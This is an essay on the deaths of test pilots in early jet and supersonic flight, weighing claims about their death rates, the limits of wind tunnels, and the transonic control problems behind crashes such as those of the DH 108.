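# Test pilot deaths in early jet and supersonic flight, and whether AI has an equivalent

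## What test pilots did and why early jets were dangerous to test

A test pilot flies an aircraft to find out how it behaves, so that other pilots can fly it safely or engineers can design a better one. The work changed in the 1940s, when jet and rocket engines gave aircraft enough power to approach the speed of sound and then pass it. Engineers did not know how an aircraft would handle at those speeds, and many of the pilots who tested them died. People often describe these deaths as necessary for progress. In this account, a small group of men agreed to the danger, their employers accepted the losses, and the public got safe aircraft without risking their own lives to test them.

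### The pilots and their employers

In *Test pilots*, an article for Britain's RAF Museum, Bracey (2020) distinguishes production test pilots from experimental ones. A production test pilot flies each aircraft as it leaves the factory and checks that it starts, manoeuvres, reaches its design speeds and lands as the specification requires. An experimental test pilot makes the first flight of a new design, then explores everything it can do, including very fast dives and stalls, and reports the results to the engineers in detail. Some men did both jobs, including Roland Beamont, who checked new Hurricane fighters for the Hawker company during the Second World War and in 1954 made the first flight of the P1A, the forerunner of Britain's supersonic Lightning.

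Research pilots flew to gather data, often in aircraft not intended for mass production. In *The Smell of Kerosene*, Mallick (2023) describes joining the Langley laboratory in Virginia as a research pilot and flying modified helicopters and jets there. Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research agency, which became NASA in 1958. Squadron pilots flew aircraft that an air force had already accepted for service.

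Manufacturers such as Bell, Douglas and de Havilland employed production and experimental test pilots. Air forces and navies also had test pilots, mostly to check that a new type of aircraft met its contract. By 1951, the US Air Force had split this work into eight phases, according to *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), an official history by the Air Force Flight Test Center. The manufacturer's pilots first showed that the prototype was airworthy. Air Force pilots then tested it against the contract, the manufacturer corrected its faults, and Air Force pilots tested the first production aircraft in enough detail to write the handbook. In the later phases, the type gradually moved to ordinary units. Manufacturers and the NACA did the pure research flying until 1947, when the Army Air Forces chose one of their own pilots, 24-year-old Captain Charles "Chuck" Yeager, to make the first attempt to break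 the sound barrier.

In Britain the Ministry of Supply, which bought military aircraft, ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, where government research pilots worked. It also ran the experimental establishment at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, which tested new types for the services. The Empire Test Pilots' School opened at Boscombe Down during the war, and the Americans copied it in September 1944. Between the wars, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School History*, an American newcomer qualified on each type of aircraft with one hour in the air and five landings, and the Army had no particular preference for pilots who had studied engineering.

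### The dry lake at Muroc

The most relevant American tests took place at Muroc, on the edge of a dry lake in California's Mojave Desert. The Army had previously done most of its testing at Wright Field, outside Dayton, Ohio. *On the Frontier* (Hallion, 1984), NASA's history of its research station at Muroc, gives public safety and secrecy as the reasons for the move. Wright Field was in a heavily residential area, where a crashing prototype could kill people on the ground, and anyone could stand at the fence and watch a secret aircraft fly. For the first American jet, the Bell XP-59A of 1942, secrecy seems to have been the deciding reason.

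Early jet engines produced little thrust, burned a lot of fuel and often went out in flight. A pilot who could not restart his engine had to glide down, so the lake bed at Muroc also helped by giving him 44 square miles of hard, flat clay to land on. The XP-59A's experimental tests ended without a serious accident, so flying a jet was not always deadly, even in 1942. The Air Force renamed Muroc in December 1949 after Captain Glen Edwards, who had died there the year before in the crash of a YB-49, a jet bomber with no fuselage or tail.

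### Mach number and the flight envelope

Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so its speed drops from about 340 metres per second at sea level to about 295 between 11,000 and 20,000 metres, where the air is colder. Mach 1 is therefore roughly 1,220 kilometres per hour at sea level and 1,060 at those heights.

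Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it goes supersonic before the aircraft does. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* puts the first supersonic pocket above the wing of the Bell X-1, the rocket aircraft that Yeager flew, at Mach 0.87. The transonic range, in which both subsonic and supersonic air flow over the aircraft, runs from about Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.2, though some writers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. This range was dangerous because shock waves formed on the wings and tail and could take away the pilot's control.

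An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it has been shown to be safe. Envelope expansion means pushing those limits outwards in small steps, starting from conditions engineers already understand. Hallion describes how this was done with the X-1. Bell's own pilots took it to about Mach 0.8, as the contract required. Yeager reached Mach 0.85 by the end of August 1947 and then went a little faster on each flight, with NACA engineers studying the records between flights. In early October, at Mach 0.94, he pulled back on the control column and the aircraft did not respond. He shut down the engine, slowed, and regained control. The engineers traced the fault to a shock wave on the tail and decided that at that speed he should use a different part of the tail to raise and lower the nose.

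On 10 October Yeager's instrument again showed Mach 0.94. That night two engineers compared the aircraft's records with radar tracking and found that the true figure was 0.997. Yeager had almost reached the speed of sound without knowing it, in a programme whose method was to control the size of each step. The engineers told him to stay below an indicated 0.96 on the next flight unless he was certain the aircraft was handling properly. On 14 October he reached Mach 1.06.

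### Why the engineers needed a pilot

Much of this knowledge should have come from wind tunnels, which blow air past a fixed model and measure the forces on it. But the tunnels of the mid-1940s failed near Mach 1, because air cannot go faster than sound through the narrowest part of a channel. A model in the tunnel makes the channel narrower, so the air passing the model reaches Mach 1 while the air upstream is still slower. Extra fan power then cannot make the upstream air any faster. Engineers call this choking, and they could not correct the measurements from a choked tunnel.

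Becker (1980), in *The High-Speed Frontier*, explains how severe the limit was. Becker ran one of the big tunnels at Langley, and a colleague there found that choking depended almost entirely on how much of the tunnel the model blocked, and hardly at all on the model's shape. For air, the blocked fraction that chokes a tunnel at Mach number M is

1 − M × (1.2 / (1 + 0.2M²))³

A model can block at most 3.7 percent of a wind tunnel's cross-section at Mach 0.8 before the airflow chokes, and only 0.2 percent at Mach 0.95. In a tunnel eight feet across, 0.2 percent is about 15 square inches, and the struts that held an ordinary model could alone block more than that.

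The alternative was to measure in flight. In the spring of 1940 Becker and John Stack, a leader of Langley's high-speed research, stood on a Virginia beach and watched a Navy pilot dive a Brewster fighter straight down at about 575 miles per hour while instruments recorded the pressure on its wing. Although the pilot came back safely, both men concluded that diving an aircraft close to its breaking point was an unacceptable way to collect data. Stack later campaigned for a special research aircraft that could reach such speeds in level flight. It could also fly high, where thin air puts less load on the structure and a pilot in trouble has more time.

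Accounts differ on how much wind tunnels had left unknown by the time the X-1 flew. Anderson writes that no tunnel data existed above Mach 0.85 in 1947, and Hallion puts the end of reliable tunnel data at the same point. Becker disagrees. Langley had given its eight-foot tunnel more power in 1945 and learned to support very small models without blocking the flow, and models of the X-1 yielded data up to about Mach 0.92 before the aircraft made its fast flights. Becker writes that the main justification for the research aircraft, that only flight could supply data above Mach 0.8, was a fallacy by the time they flew at transonic speeds.

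Becker had a stake in defending the tunnels, but the account is specific about equipment and dates and is hard to dismiss. Even so, the engineers at Muroc could not necessarily have relied on those numbers. Langley's staff also collected data by dropping weighted shapes from high-flying aircraft, firing models on rockets, and diving a fighter with small models fixed to its wing. By mid-1946 the results disagreed so badly that aircraft companies were asking why. A group of Langley engineers investigated and found that the broad trends matched, but they could not explain large differences for complete aircraft shapes. Nine months later they had no new conclusions. An engineer planning Yeager's flights thus had several conflicting sets of figures, almost nothing from conventional tunnels between about Mach 0.95 and 1.1, and no sure way to tell which figures were right except by flying.

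The lasting remedy for choking was a tunnel with slots in its walls. Corneliussen, in *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*, describes Langley engineers trying the idea in a small pilot tunnel in 1947, the year of Yeager's flight. Langley did not begin converting its eight-foot tunnel until January 1950. Bracey says that wind tunnels were rarely used in this period, which may be fair to some British firms but does not fit the NACA. Langley had plenty of tunnels and used them heavily, but their data became unreliable at transonic speeds, where designers most needed it.

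Computer simulation barely existed, so it could not fill the gap. Edwin Link had built a ground trainer in 1929, but its instruments matched no particular aircraft (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). People used it to learn to fly, but it could not predict what a new design would do. Digital computers fast enough to simulate an aircraft in real time became a commercial success only in the early 1960s. At Muroc in 1946, a "computer" was a person, nearly always a woman, who measured wavy lines on strips of film over a light box and worked out the results with a slide rule.

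Those strips stayed in the aircraft until it landed, and a crash could destroy them. The XP-59A of 1942 sent no data to the ground. Its main recorder was a camera pointed at a panel of instruments, and the engineers measured the force on the control stick with a modified fish scale. The X-1 carried about 500 pounds of recording equipment, more than any aircraft before it, but its radio link had only six channels, for data such as airspeed, altitude and the position of the controls. Walter Williams, who led the NACA team at Muroc, later explained that the link was there so that if they lost the aircraft, they could at least learn a little about why. Nobody on the ground could watch the stresses build up and tell the pilot to stop, so he had to notice the trouble himself, get out of it, and remember it.

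Getting out of the aircraft was harder still. A jet pilot could no longer rely on a parachute alone, because he first needed something to throw him well clear of the aircraft. Britain flew its first jet in 1941, but the authorities did not decide to put Martin-Baker's ejection seat in all new service jets until June 1947, according to the company's *Mk1 Ejection Seat*. The seat was first used in an emergency on 30 May 1949, when the test pilot John Lancaster ejected from an experimental flying wing that had gone out of control at 3,000 feet. After ejecting, the pilot still had to undo his harness to get away from the seat and then pull the ripcord, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *History of ejection seats*. Lancaster was also lucky to be flying alone, because the second crew position had no ejection seat, according to Aviation Week.

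### The claim about test pilots' deaths

Neil Armstrong, who flew from Edwards as a research pilot before he became an astronaut, wrote in the foreword to Hallion's history that "fine men were lost at those boundaries in the pursuit of knowledge", and called their deaths sacrifices. Williams, by contrast, "never bought the philosophy this is a dangerous business" and believed that careful preparation could get an aircraft through the sound barrier without killing anyone.

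Armstrong's picture is the familiar one, and in its full form it has seven separate premises. Anyone who wants to know whether AI has an equivalent of the test pilot has to decide how much of that picture is true.

1. Test pilots died at a high rate, even by the standards of military flying at the time.
2. Unknown flight conditions caused the deaths. Engine failures, bad maintenance and ordinary mistakes did not.
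3. The deaths produced knowledge, which engineers then used and could not have got in a cheaper way.
4. The cost was concentrated on test pilots. Squadron pilots, in particular, did not go on dying of the same faults.
5. The pilots consented, which means that they understood the risk and could have refused it.
6. The institutions that employed them knew what the work cost in lives and accepted it.
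7. The public was spared, both on the ground beneath the tests and later as passengers.

Howard Lilly, an NACA pilot, died at Muroc in May 1948 in a Douglas D-558-1, a research aircraft built for transonic flight. Corneliussen cites the crash as evidence that such aircraft endangered their pilots, and they did. But Becker records that the crash was caused by engine failure, so Lilly's death belongs in any count of test pilots killed but isn't evidence that the speed of sound killed them. The NACA had preferred the Douglas aircraft to the X-1 partly because a jet engine seemed safer than a rocket.

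## How many test pilots died

The first premise, that test pilots died at a high rate, is hard to check. No air force or ministry seems to have published a full count of the test pilots it lost in the 1940s and 1950s. Writers have mostly relied on a figure of 62 pilot deaths at Edwards Air Force Base in 36 weeks of 1952, which almost certainly describes a different group of pilots. The better counts are smaller and mostly British, and each covers only part of the profession.

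### The 62 deaths of 1952

In *The Right Stuff*, a 1979 bestseller about test pilots and the first American astronauts, Wolfe writes that in 1952, when the Douglas test pilot Bill Bridgeman was flying at Edwards, 62 Air Force pilots died in 36 weeks of training, or 1.7 a week. He adds that this figure covers only trainee fighter pilots and leaves out the test pilots, Bridgeman's colleagues, who were also dying fairly regularly.

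Wolfe doesn't say where the trainees were, but they were very probably not at the base where he places Bridgeman. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's history, flight testing became that base's full-time mission in October 1945, and the school that moved there in 1951 taught test pilots. Just before giving the figure of 62, Wolfe gives a similar one, 22 deaths in eleven weeks, for a combat course at Nellis, a base near Las Vegas that did train fighter pilots.

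Wolfe gives no source for the 62 in that passage. The figure may have come from Time's cover story of 27 April 1953 on the Douglas X-3, a research aircraft that Bridgeman was testing at Edwards, but that is a guess.

Later writers dropped Wolfe's qualification. The Smithsonian magazine blog post *Neil Armstrong's X-15 flight over Pasadena*, which retells an episode from James Hansen's biography *First Man*, says 62 pilots died at Edwards during nine months of 1952, about seven a month. *How Landing the First Man on the Moon Cost Dozens of Lives* (Niiler, 2018) cites Hansen's book for the claim that seven test pilots died there each month during part of that year.

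Hansen's figure of seven deaths a month probably comes from Wolfe's 62 deaths in 36 weeks, not from a separate count. Thirty-six weeks is a little over eight months, but counting four weeks to the month makes it nine, and 62 divided by nine is 6.9. If Wolfe is the source, someone mistook trainee fighter pilots at an unnamed base for test pilots at Edwards.

The popular idea that a test pilot died about once a week may have a similar history. Flashbak's *A Look at the Mercury Seven* credits Wolfe with the impression that there was a funeral every week, and adds, without a source, that a quarter of postwar test pilots died. That figure could well be Wolfe's 23 percent, which is a career Navy pilot's chance of dying in an accident. Historians at the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office call Wolfe's portrait of the Edwards pilots "somewhat exaggerated" in *Other Voices*, a collection of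 colleagues' memories of Chuck Yeager. But Wolfe was more careful with the figure of 62 deaths than the people who repeated it.

Even if Wolfe was wrong about who the 62 were, it is very unlikely that they were test pilots at Edwards. In *Other Voices*, Albert Boyd, who ran the Air Force's Flight Test Division, remembers going through all 125 of its pilots in 1947 to choose one for the X-1. With 62 deaths, a group that size would have lost half its pilots in under nine months. The comparison is rough, because Boyd's division was at Wright Field five years before the deaths and manufacturers had their own pilots at Edwards, but 62 is far too many for a group of around that size.

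Accident numbers lead to the same conclusion. Solski writes in *Flight Test Safety* that all fighter and bomber testing in the 1950s had about 25 accidents a year. Solski taught at the National Test Pilot School but gives no source, so the figure may be little more than professional lore. It also includes accidents that killed nobody. At that rate, there would have been about 17 accidents in 36 weeks. To reach 62 deaths, all 17 would have had to happen at Edwards and kill between three and four people on average, at a time when most fighters had one seat.

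The Flight Test Center's history singles out 1948 as a particularly tragic year, with at least 13 recorded fatalities. That year would hardly stand out if 62 test pilots had died at the base in 1952. The history warns that "surviving records are very incomplete", so several deaths could be missing, but it is difficult to see how 62 could be.

### What the records from Edwards contain

The best American figure available for a single year and place is 13 for 1948, but the history gives it as a number of fatalities, not of test pilots. Here too, Smithsonian magazine reports the fatalities as 13 test pilots. Niiler notes that the YB-49 crash that June killed four other crew members along with Glen Edwards, so that accident alone may account for five of the 13. Howard Lilly's crash a month earlier may account for another. The number of test pilots killed was therefore probably below 13, unless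 the missing records contain more test pilot deaths.

NASA, one of the employers at Edwards, has published the names of the pilots who died flying aircraft from its research centre there, including those who died when the centre belonged to the NACA. Lilly died in 1948. The next death came 18 years later, in June 1966, when the swirling air behind the wingtip of an XB-70 bomber caught Joseph Walker's F-104. In between, the centre's pilots flew the X-1, took the Douglas Skyrocket to Mach 2 and began flying the X-15. None of them died in the centre's aircraft in 1952, the year of the supposed 62 deaths.

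This is a very good record for some of the most exotic flying in the world, but it covers few people. Only six NACA pilots ever flew the X-1. In a group that small, one more crash would have doubled the number of deaths. The list also covers only one organisation, so it leaves out Captain Mel Apt, an Air Force pilot in an Air Force programme, who died at Edwards in the X-2 in September 1956 after becoming the first person to fly faster than Mach 3.

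### The British counts

Britain's most useful figures come from a written answer in Parliament. In June 1950, according to Hansard (1950), the official record of debates, an MP named Barnett Janner asked the Minister of Supply how many of the ministry's test pilots and crews had died during tests since the war. The minister, George Strauss, gave these numbers:

| Period | Staff killed in tests |
|---|---|
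| July to December 1945 | 12 |
| 1946 | 3 |
| 1947 | 2 |
| 1948 | 8 |
| 1949 | 5 |

That makes 30 deaths in four and a half years. The employer gave these figures at the time, broken down by year, and no American source is as good. But Janner asked about pilots and crews, and Strauss answered about "staff" who died in "tests of all kinds". The 30 probably include observers and engineers as well as pilots, and deaths in tests of equipment as well as aircraft.

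The official figures leave out everyone who worked for a manufacturer. They also include none of the deaths in the deadliest British research aircraft of the period, the de Havilland DH 108, a small tailless jet built to study swept wings. The company made three, and all three crashed, each killing its pilot. Geoffrey de Havilland, the founder's son, died in September 1946 but was not counted because he worked for the company rather than the ministry. The other two pilots died flying from the Royal Aircraft Establishment in February and May 1950. Strauss gave his answer after their deaths, but it only covered years before 1950.

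Deaths rose from two in 1947 to eight in 1948, when British pilots were approaching the speed of sound, but the numbers are too small to show that the work became more dangerous. The ministry lost 18 people from 1946 to 1949, an average of 4.5 a year. If the danger had stayed constant and each death had been independent of the others, chance alone would have produced two or fewer deaths in about one year in six, and eight or more in about one year in twelve. Real deaths also come in clusters, because one crash can kill a whole crew, so the yearly totals should vary even more than this.

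The 12 deaths in the last half of 1945 are harder to attribute to chance, since a steady rate of 4.5 a year would give two or three in six months. The war with Japan was still going on when that period began, and the obvious explanation is that test flying decreased after the war. If so, the drop from 12 to 3 may show only that fewer people were testing aircraft, not that the work became safer.

The widest British count is Thunder and Lightnings' *Test Flying Memorial*, an online database that puts the number of dead at about 400 in Britain. The project began in 2006 at the magazine *Aeroplane Monthly*, where John Maynard and Michael Oakey set out to produce a handwritten roll of honour for the museum at Farnborough. Maynard drew mainly on the work of the test-flying historians Derek Collier Webb and Harald Penrose. The original website later disappeared, and the present database was reconstructed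 from an archived copy. Its editor warns that it probably differs in places from the finished roll.

Maynard's rules for inclusion are broad. They cover pilots, navigators, radio and radar operators, observers, armament specialists and craftsmen with a job to do on the flight. Eligible flights include tests of prototypes, trials of engines, propellers, weapons, radar and landing aids, and checks of production aircraft before a customer accepted them. Foreign aircraft count if the British services or airlines were considering buying them. Official tests of captured enemy aircraft also count. Deaths at air displays count only if a prototype was flying as part of its test programme.

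These rules suit a memorial, which should leave nobody out, but they make the total less useful for judging how dangerous it was to be an experimental test pilot in the jet age. One entry records two men who died in a D.H.4 biplane in 1918, and many others will be from wartime production and equipment tests. To find how many of the 400 were pilots who died from 1945 to 1960, someone would have to sort the entries by date and separate the pilots from the other crew.

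Ken Ellis, a historian who spent 20 years on a two-volume study of British test pilots, counted only pilots. He told Tedeschi, in an interview in *A Most Hazardous Occupation*, that he had written short biographies of 377 test pilots from 1910 to the present. Of these, 101 (27 percent) died while testing prototypes or production aircraft. Deaths peaked in the Second World War and again in the Cold War. At the time of the interview, no British test pilot had died testing aircraft this century.

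Ellis's figure of 27 percent is close to Flashbak's "quarter" but doesn't confirm the popular version, because Ellis covers a century of British flying and Flashbak was writing about Americans in the 1950s. Ellis's readers were surprised by how low the total was.

The 377 are also the pilots Ellis chose to write about, which could bias the percentage in either direction. A pilot who died in a famous crash has a good chance of a biography, which would push the percentage up, but so does one who survived for decades and made many first flights. Penrose, for example, was chief test pilot at Westland from 1931 to 1953 and flew 11 prototypes for the first time. A production test pilot who died within months of starting at a factory may have left too little behind to fill an entry. Ellis tried to include little-known pilots, which should reduce the bias, but nobody knows how many are still missing.

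### What a death rate needs

None of these figures is a rate. To say that test pilots died more often than other people, one has to divide the deaths by the number of pilots and the time for which they were at risk. The usual unit is deaths per 1,000 pilot-years:

deaths ÷ (number of pilots × average years at risk) × 1,000

If 100 pilots each test aircraft for ten years and 20 of them die, the rate is 20 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, or a 2 percent chance that a given pilot dies in any one year.

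The death rate depends first on who counts as a test pilot. Someone who checked finished fighters at a factory and someone who flew the X-2 both had that job title. Including the factory pilots would greatly increase the number of pilots and add a different kind of death. The same definition has to be used to count both deaths and pilots, but the counts available for the 1940s and 1950s almost never use the same one.

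The only American figures that can be combined show how hard it is to calculate a death rate. Boyd had 125 pilots in 1947, and at least 13 people died at Muroc in 1948. That gives 104 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, or about a one-in-ten chance of dying each year. But the 13 probably include engineers, Lilly of the NACA and perhaps company pilots, none of whom were among Boyd's 125. If half of the 13 were Air Force test pilots, the rate falls to about 52. On the other hand, Boyd's pilots also flew from Wright Field and elsewhere, and the 13 leave out any who died there. Finally, historians remember 1948 because it was bad, and a rate calculated from the worst year on record will be higher than the rate over a career.

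Ellis's figures have the right people above and below the line, since all 101 of the dead are among the 377. What is missing is time. Ellis gives no average length of career in the interview, so the rate depends on what one assumes:

| Average years spent testing | Deaths per 1,000 pilot-years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 15 | 18 |

Penrose's 22 years as chief test pilot show that long careers were possible, but many of the 101 who died must have had short ones. An average career of five to 15 years seems reasonable. The table also covers the whole century, but deaths peaked in the war and the Cold War, so the rate in those years was presumably higher than the average.

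Death rates can be given per year, per flying hour or per flight, and the choice changes the answer. A rocket aircraft might fly only a few times a month, for a few minutes under power, so its pilot's risk could be enormous per hour but moderate per year. The yearly rate is the right measure for someone deciding whether to take the job, while the rate per flight is better for comparing aircraft.

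### Deaths per flight

Four research aircraft show what a rate per flight can and cannot establish.

| Aircraft | Flights | Pilots killed in flight | Deaths per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell X-1 (the original three) | about 157 | 0 | 0 |
| X-15 | 199 | 1 | 1 in 199 |
| Bell X-2 | at least 11 | 1 | at most 1 in 11 |
| DH 108 | no confirmed total | 3 | unknown |

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that reached the edge of space in the 1960s. Its only fatality was Major Michael Adams, whose aircraft broke up after re-entering the atmosphere on 15 November 1967. According to NASA, this was the 191st of the programme's 199 flights. If the programme had ended after 190, its death rate would have been zero, and people might now remember the X-15 as perfectly safe. Statisticians therefore estimate the range of risks that could reasonably have produced a result. For one death in 199 flights, the usual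 95 percent range is a risk of death per flight between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 36.

The same reasoning applies to an aircraft with no deaths. If each flight carries a risk p of a death, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 157 flights, that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.9 percent. The X-1's record of no deaths therefore rules out a risk above roughly 1 in 50 per flight, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it does not show that the X-1 was safer than the X-15.

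Even this calculation wrongly treats all 157 flights as equally dangerous. The first ten were unpowered glides, and Yeager made two later flights for film cameras. Only 29 have a recorded speed of Mach 1 or more. If only those flights matter, the record is compatible with a risk of death of almost 1 in 10 per flight. The engineers' cautious method may well have made the X-1 safer than that, but the absence of deaths is weak evidence that it did.

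The X-2's death rate depends on whether an explosion before release is counted. Lieutenant Colonel Frank "Pete" Everest made nine flights in the aircraft, Captain Iven Kincheloe took it above 100,000 feet, and Apt died on his first flight in it. That makes at least 11 flights, and a rate of at most one death per 11 flights. But in 1953 an X-2 had exploded while still attached to its carrier aircraft, killing two men. This was a test of the X-2 on any ordinary understanding, though the aircraft never flew free that day. Counting it raises the number of deaths from one to three without adding any flights.

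Three pilots are known to have died in the DH 108, but the number of flights is uncertain. The three aircraft would have had to make almost 600 flights between them for their death rate to be as low as the X-15's. Every DH 108 built was lost, and no pilot survived a loss. This is a worse result than any of the American programmes had, even allowing for how few aircraft were involved.

At the X-15's rate of 1 death in 199 flights, a pilot who made 24 flights, as Walker did, had about an 11 percent chance of dying on one of them. For Adams, who made seven, the risk was about 3.5 percent. Walker survived the X-15 and died in an F-104, a type the Air Force already had in service.

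A table of research programmes leaves out deaths like Walker's. Lilly also flew the X-1 safely, making six flights before he died in another aircraft. Both men are part of the X-1's perfect record, although both died flying for the same research centre. Research pilots spent much of their working lives in other aircraft, flying alongside a colleague's test, travelling or practising, which was also dangerous. Deaths per flight in a famous programme can therefore understate the risk of the job, even when the flight total is exact.

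### The range the evidence supports

The surviving annual counts for each organisation or base are in single or low double figures. Britain's Ministry of Supply lost between two and eight people a year from 1946 to 1949, and Muroc lost at least 13 in 1948. Adding the manufacturers and the other American bases would raise the total, perhaps to several dozen a year for the two countries together. That would still be far below the rate of 62 deaths in 36 weeks at Edwards alone, which would be about 90 a year.

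The figures are consistent with between 20 and 100 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, but the top of that range is less believable than the bottom. The lower part comes from Ellis's 377 pilots and depends on a guess about the length of their careers. The top comes from a single bad year at Muroc, with counts of deaths and pilots that do not quite match. At 100 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, about 65 percent of pilots would die within ten years, whereas Ellis found that 27 percent died over their whole careers. American research flying may have been more dangerous than British testing as a whole, but it is hard to believe that it stayed that dangerous for long. A sustained rate of 20 to 50 is more likely, and at that rate between 18 and 40 percent of pilots would die within ten years.

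The first half of the premise holds, since test pilots died at a very high rate by the standards of almost any civilian job. It is less certain that the rate was high for military flying, because ordinary fighter pilots were also dying in large numbers in those years. Wolfe's 62 are a fair example, since they were learning to fly aircraft that test pilots had already finished testing.

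## How aircraft went out of control near and beyond the speed of sound

The second premise is that unknown flight conditions killed test pilots, rather than ordinary failures and mistakes. Checking it requires knowing what could go wrong near Mach 1 that did not at lower speeds. In the 1940s, the main danger was that shock waves pushed the nose down, or shook it violently up and down, while making the controls less effective. In the 1950s, designers made aircraft longer and thinner, and some of these swung sideways and broke up when the pilot rolled too fast.

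### Shock waves and the controls

At ordinary speeds, the lift on a wing acts about a quarter of the way back from its front edge. The horizontal tail balances the aircraft, and the pilot raises or lowers the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap along the back of the tail. As the aircraft nears the speed of sound, the pocket of supersonic air above the wing ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. Engineers call the resulting changes in lift, drag, balance and control compressibility effects. In a dive they could build on one another:

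1. As the speed rises, the shock moves back along the wing. The area of low pressure ahead of it grows, so the lift acts further back, closer to the middle of the wing. This tips the nose down.
2. Behind the shock, the air breaks away from the wing. The wing loses lift and sends less air downwards over the tail. That downward flow had been helping to hold the nose up, so the nose drops further.
3. The pilot pulls back on the stick, but the elevator has lost much of its force. At low speed, moving the elevator changes the pressure over the whole tail, because pressure changes spread forward through the air at the speed of sound. They cannot spread forward through supersonic air, so once a shock forms on the tail, the elevator affects only the small area behind it.
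4. The dive steepens, the aircraft goes faster, and all of these effects get worse.

Hallion adds that turbulent air from the wing could hit the tail hard enough to tear it off. He lists the P-38 Lightning, an American Second World War fighter, as an early aircraft affected by compressibility. If the aircraft held together, the pilot had some chance of recovering at lower altitude, where denser air slowed the aircraft and warmer air raised the speed of sound. The Mach number therefore fell, and the elevator began to work again.

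The NACA measured how suddenly the controls could change in the Douglas D-558-1 Skystreak, the type in which Howard Lilly died. At Mach 0.82 the pilot needed five pounds of force on the control wheel to keep the aircraft balanced. At Mach 0.87, only 6 percent faster, he needed 30. When the X-1's elevator stopped working near Mach 1, Yeager tilted the entire horizontal tail instead. This still works when there is a shock wave in front of the elevator, because it changes the airflow from the tail's front edge.

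### The three DH 108s

The DH 108 had no horizontal tail to tilt. Its pilot controlled both pitch and roll with flaps on the back of the swept wings, so a shock wave on the wing could upset the lift and the controls together. The aircraft also lacked the damping that a tail provides. When the nose of an ordinary aircraft swings up, the tail swings down and the air below pushes back against it, which takes energy out of the motion.

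If θ is the angle by which the nose has moved away from steady flight, a simple model of the motion is

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω is the natural frequency, which measures how fast the nose swings back and forth, and ζ is the damping ratio. With a damping ratio of 0.2, each swing is a little over a quarter as large as the one before. With no damping, the swings never die out, and with a negative ratio they grow. At −0.1, each swing is almost twice the size of the last, so a one-degree swing becomes about 12 degrees after four cycles. Shock waves can make the damping negative because they move along the wing slightly later than the nose moves, and the change in lift then pushes the nose further in the direction it is already going.

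Something like this killed Geoffrey de Havilland on 27 September 1946. According to MiGFlug's blog post *Three Were Built. All Three Killed Their Pilots* (2026), he flew the second of the three DH 108s over the Thames Estuary that evening and dived from 10,000 feet. At about 5,000 feet and Mach 0.88, the nose began to pitch violently up and down. The loads cracked the main spar, which holds the wings, and both wings failed. De Havilland's head had struck the canopy hard enough to break his neck.

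The best evidence for this explanation comes from Eric Brown, a naval test pilot who set out to reproduce the crash. He dived a DH 108 towards the same speed, and at Mach 0.88 it began to pitch so hard that his chin repeatedly struck his chest. The motion stopped when he pulled back the stick and throttle together. Being short probably saved him, because his head did not hit the canopy as de Havilland's had.

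The Northrop X-4, an American research aircraft with a similar shape, had a milder version of the same fault. Hallion reports that it started pitching at about Mach 0.88, that pilots compared the motion to driving over a washboard road, and that it was severe by Mach 0.94. NACA pilots nevertheless made 82 flights in one of the two X-4s without a death. Height probably explains part of the difference, since American research aircraft did most of their fast flying high up. The pressure that moving air puts on an aircraft is

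0.7 × (air pressure) × M²

At Mach 0.88, dynamic pressure is about 2.8 times as great at 5,000 feet as at 30,000 feet, so the same swing of the nose puts almost three times the load on the wings. De Havilland's aircraft was meant for an attempt on the world speed record, and pilots then had to fly such attempts close to the ground.

Popular accounts tend to give the same cause for all three DH 108 crashes. MiGFlug's summary, for example, lists a "violent transonic pitch oscillation" as the aircraft's fatal flaw, but this contradicts the same post's description of the last crash.

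Squadron Leader Stuart Muller-Rowland died on 15 February 1950 in the third aircraft, which had a more powerful engine, an ejection seat and powered controls meant to reduce the pitching. Its left wing came off in a dive near Brickhill in Buckinghamshire and, according to MiGFlug, oscillations broke his neck. The injury and the broken wing both fit de Havilland's accident, so transonic oscillation is the most likely explanation. It isn't certain, because neither fact shows why the aircraft was diving. If the pilot had passed out from lack of oxygen, for example, the aircraft could have reached the same speed and broken up in the same way.

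Squadron Leader George Genders died on 1 May 1950 in the first DH 108, which de Havilland had built for low-speed tests. During one of these tests it tumbled into an upside-down spin, and Genders jumped too low for his parachute to open fully. The crash probably resulted from the way swept wings stall, and the speed of sound played no part. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Air drifts outwards along a swept wing, so the tips tend to stall first. Because the tips are behind the centre of gravity, the nose rises when they lose lift, and the stall gets deeper. American pilots had the same trouble, called pitch-up, in several swept-wing aircraft. The DH 108's control surfaces were also near the wingtips, and it had no tail to push the nose back down. De Havilland evidently expected spins, because it put anti-spin parachutes on the wingtips.

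One of the three deaths was therefore almost certainly due to transonic flight, one probably was, and one was not. MiGFlug also says the three aircraft made 480 flights in total. If that is right, a pilot died about once every 160 flights of the DH 108.

### Why a fast roll could be fatal

The other great danger is inertia coupling, or roll coupling. In a fast roll, an aircraft with most of its weight in a long fuselage can swing violently up, down or sideways. Phillips (1948), in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*, worked out the theory at the NACA's Langley laboratory six years before inertia coupling became a serious problem for pilots.

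Phillips found the problem by accident, according to his NASA memoir, *Journey in Aeronautical Research*. In 1947 Langley's engineers wanted to know whether the X-1's elevator would work near Mach 1, so they dropped a 1,350-pound model of the aircraft from a great height. Phillips flew model aeroplanes and habitually looked along them from behind to check that the wings were straight. The X-1 model's wing was twisted by about an eighth of an inch at each tip, enough to make it roll at 250 degrees per second. The engineers fixed small wedges to the wing to counteract the roll, but the model still rolled as it fell. At about Mach 0.75, before shock waves should have caused serious trouble, the nose began to swing so far up and down that the wing stalled in both directions. Phillips suspected that the rolling was responsible.

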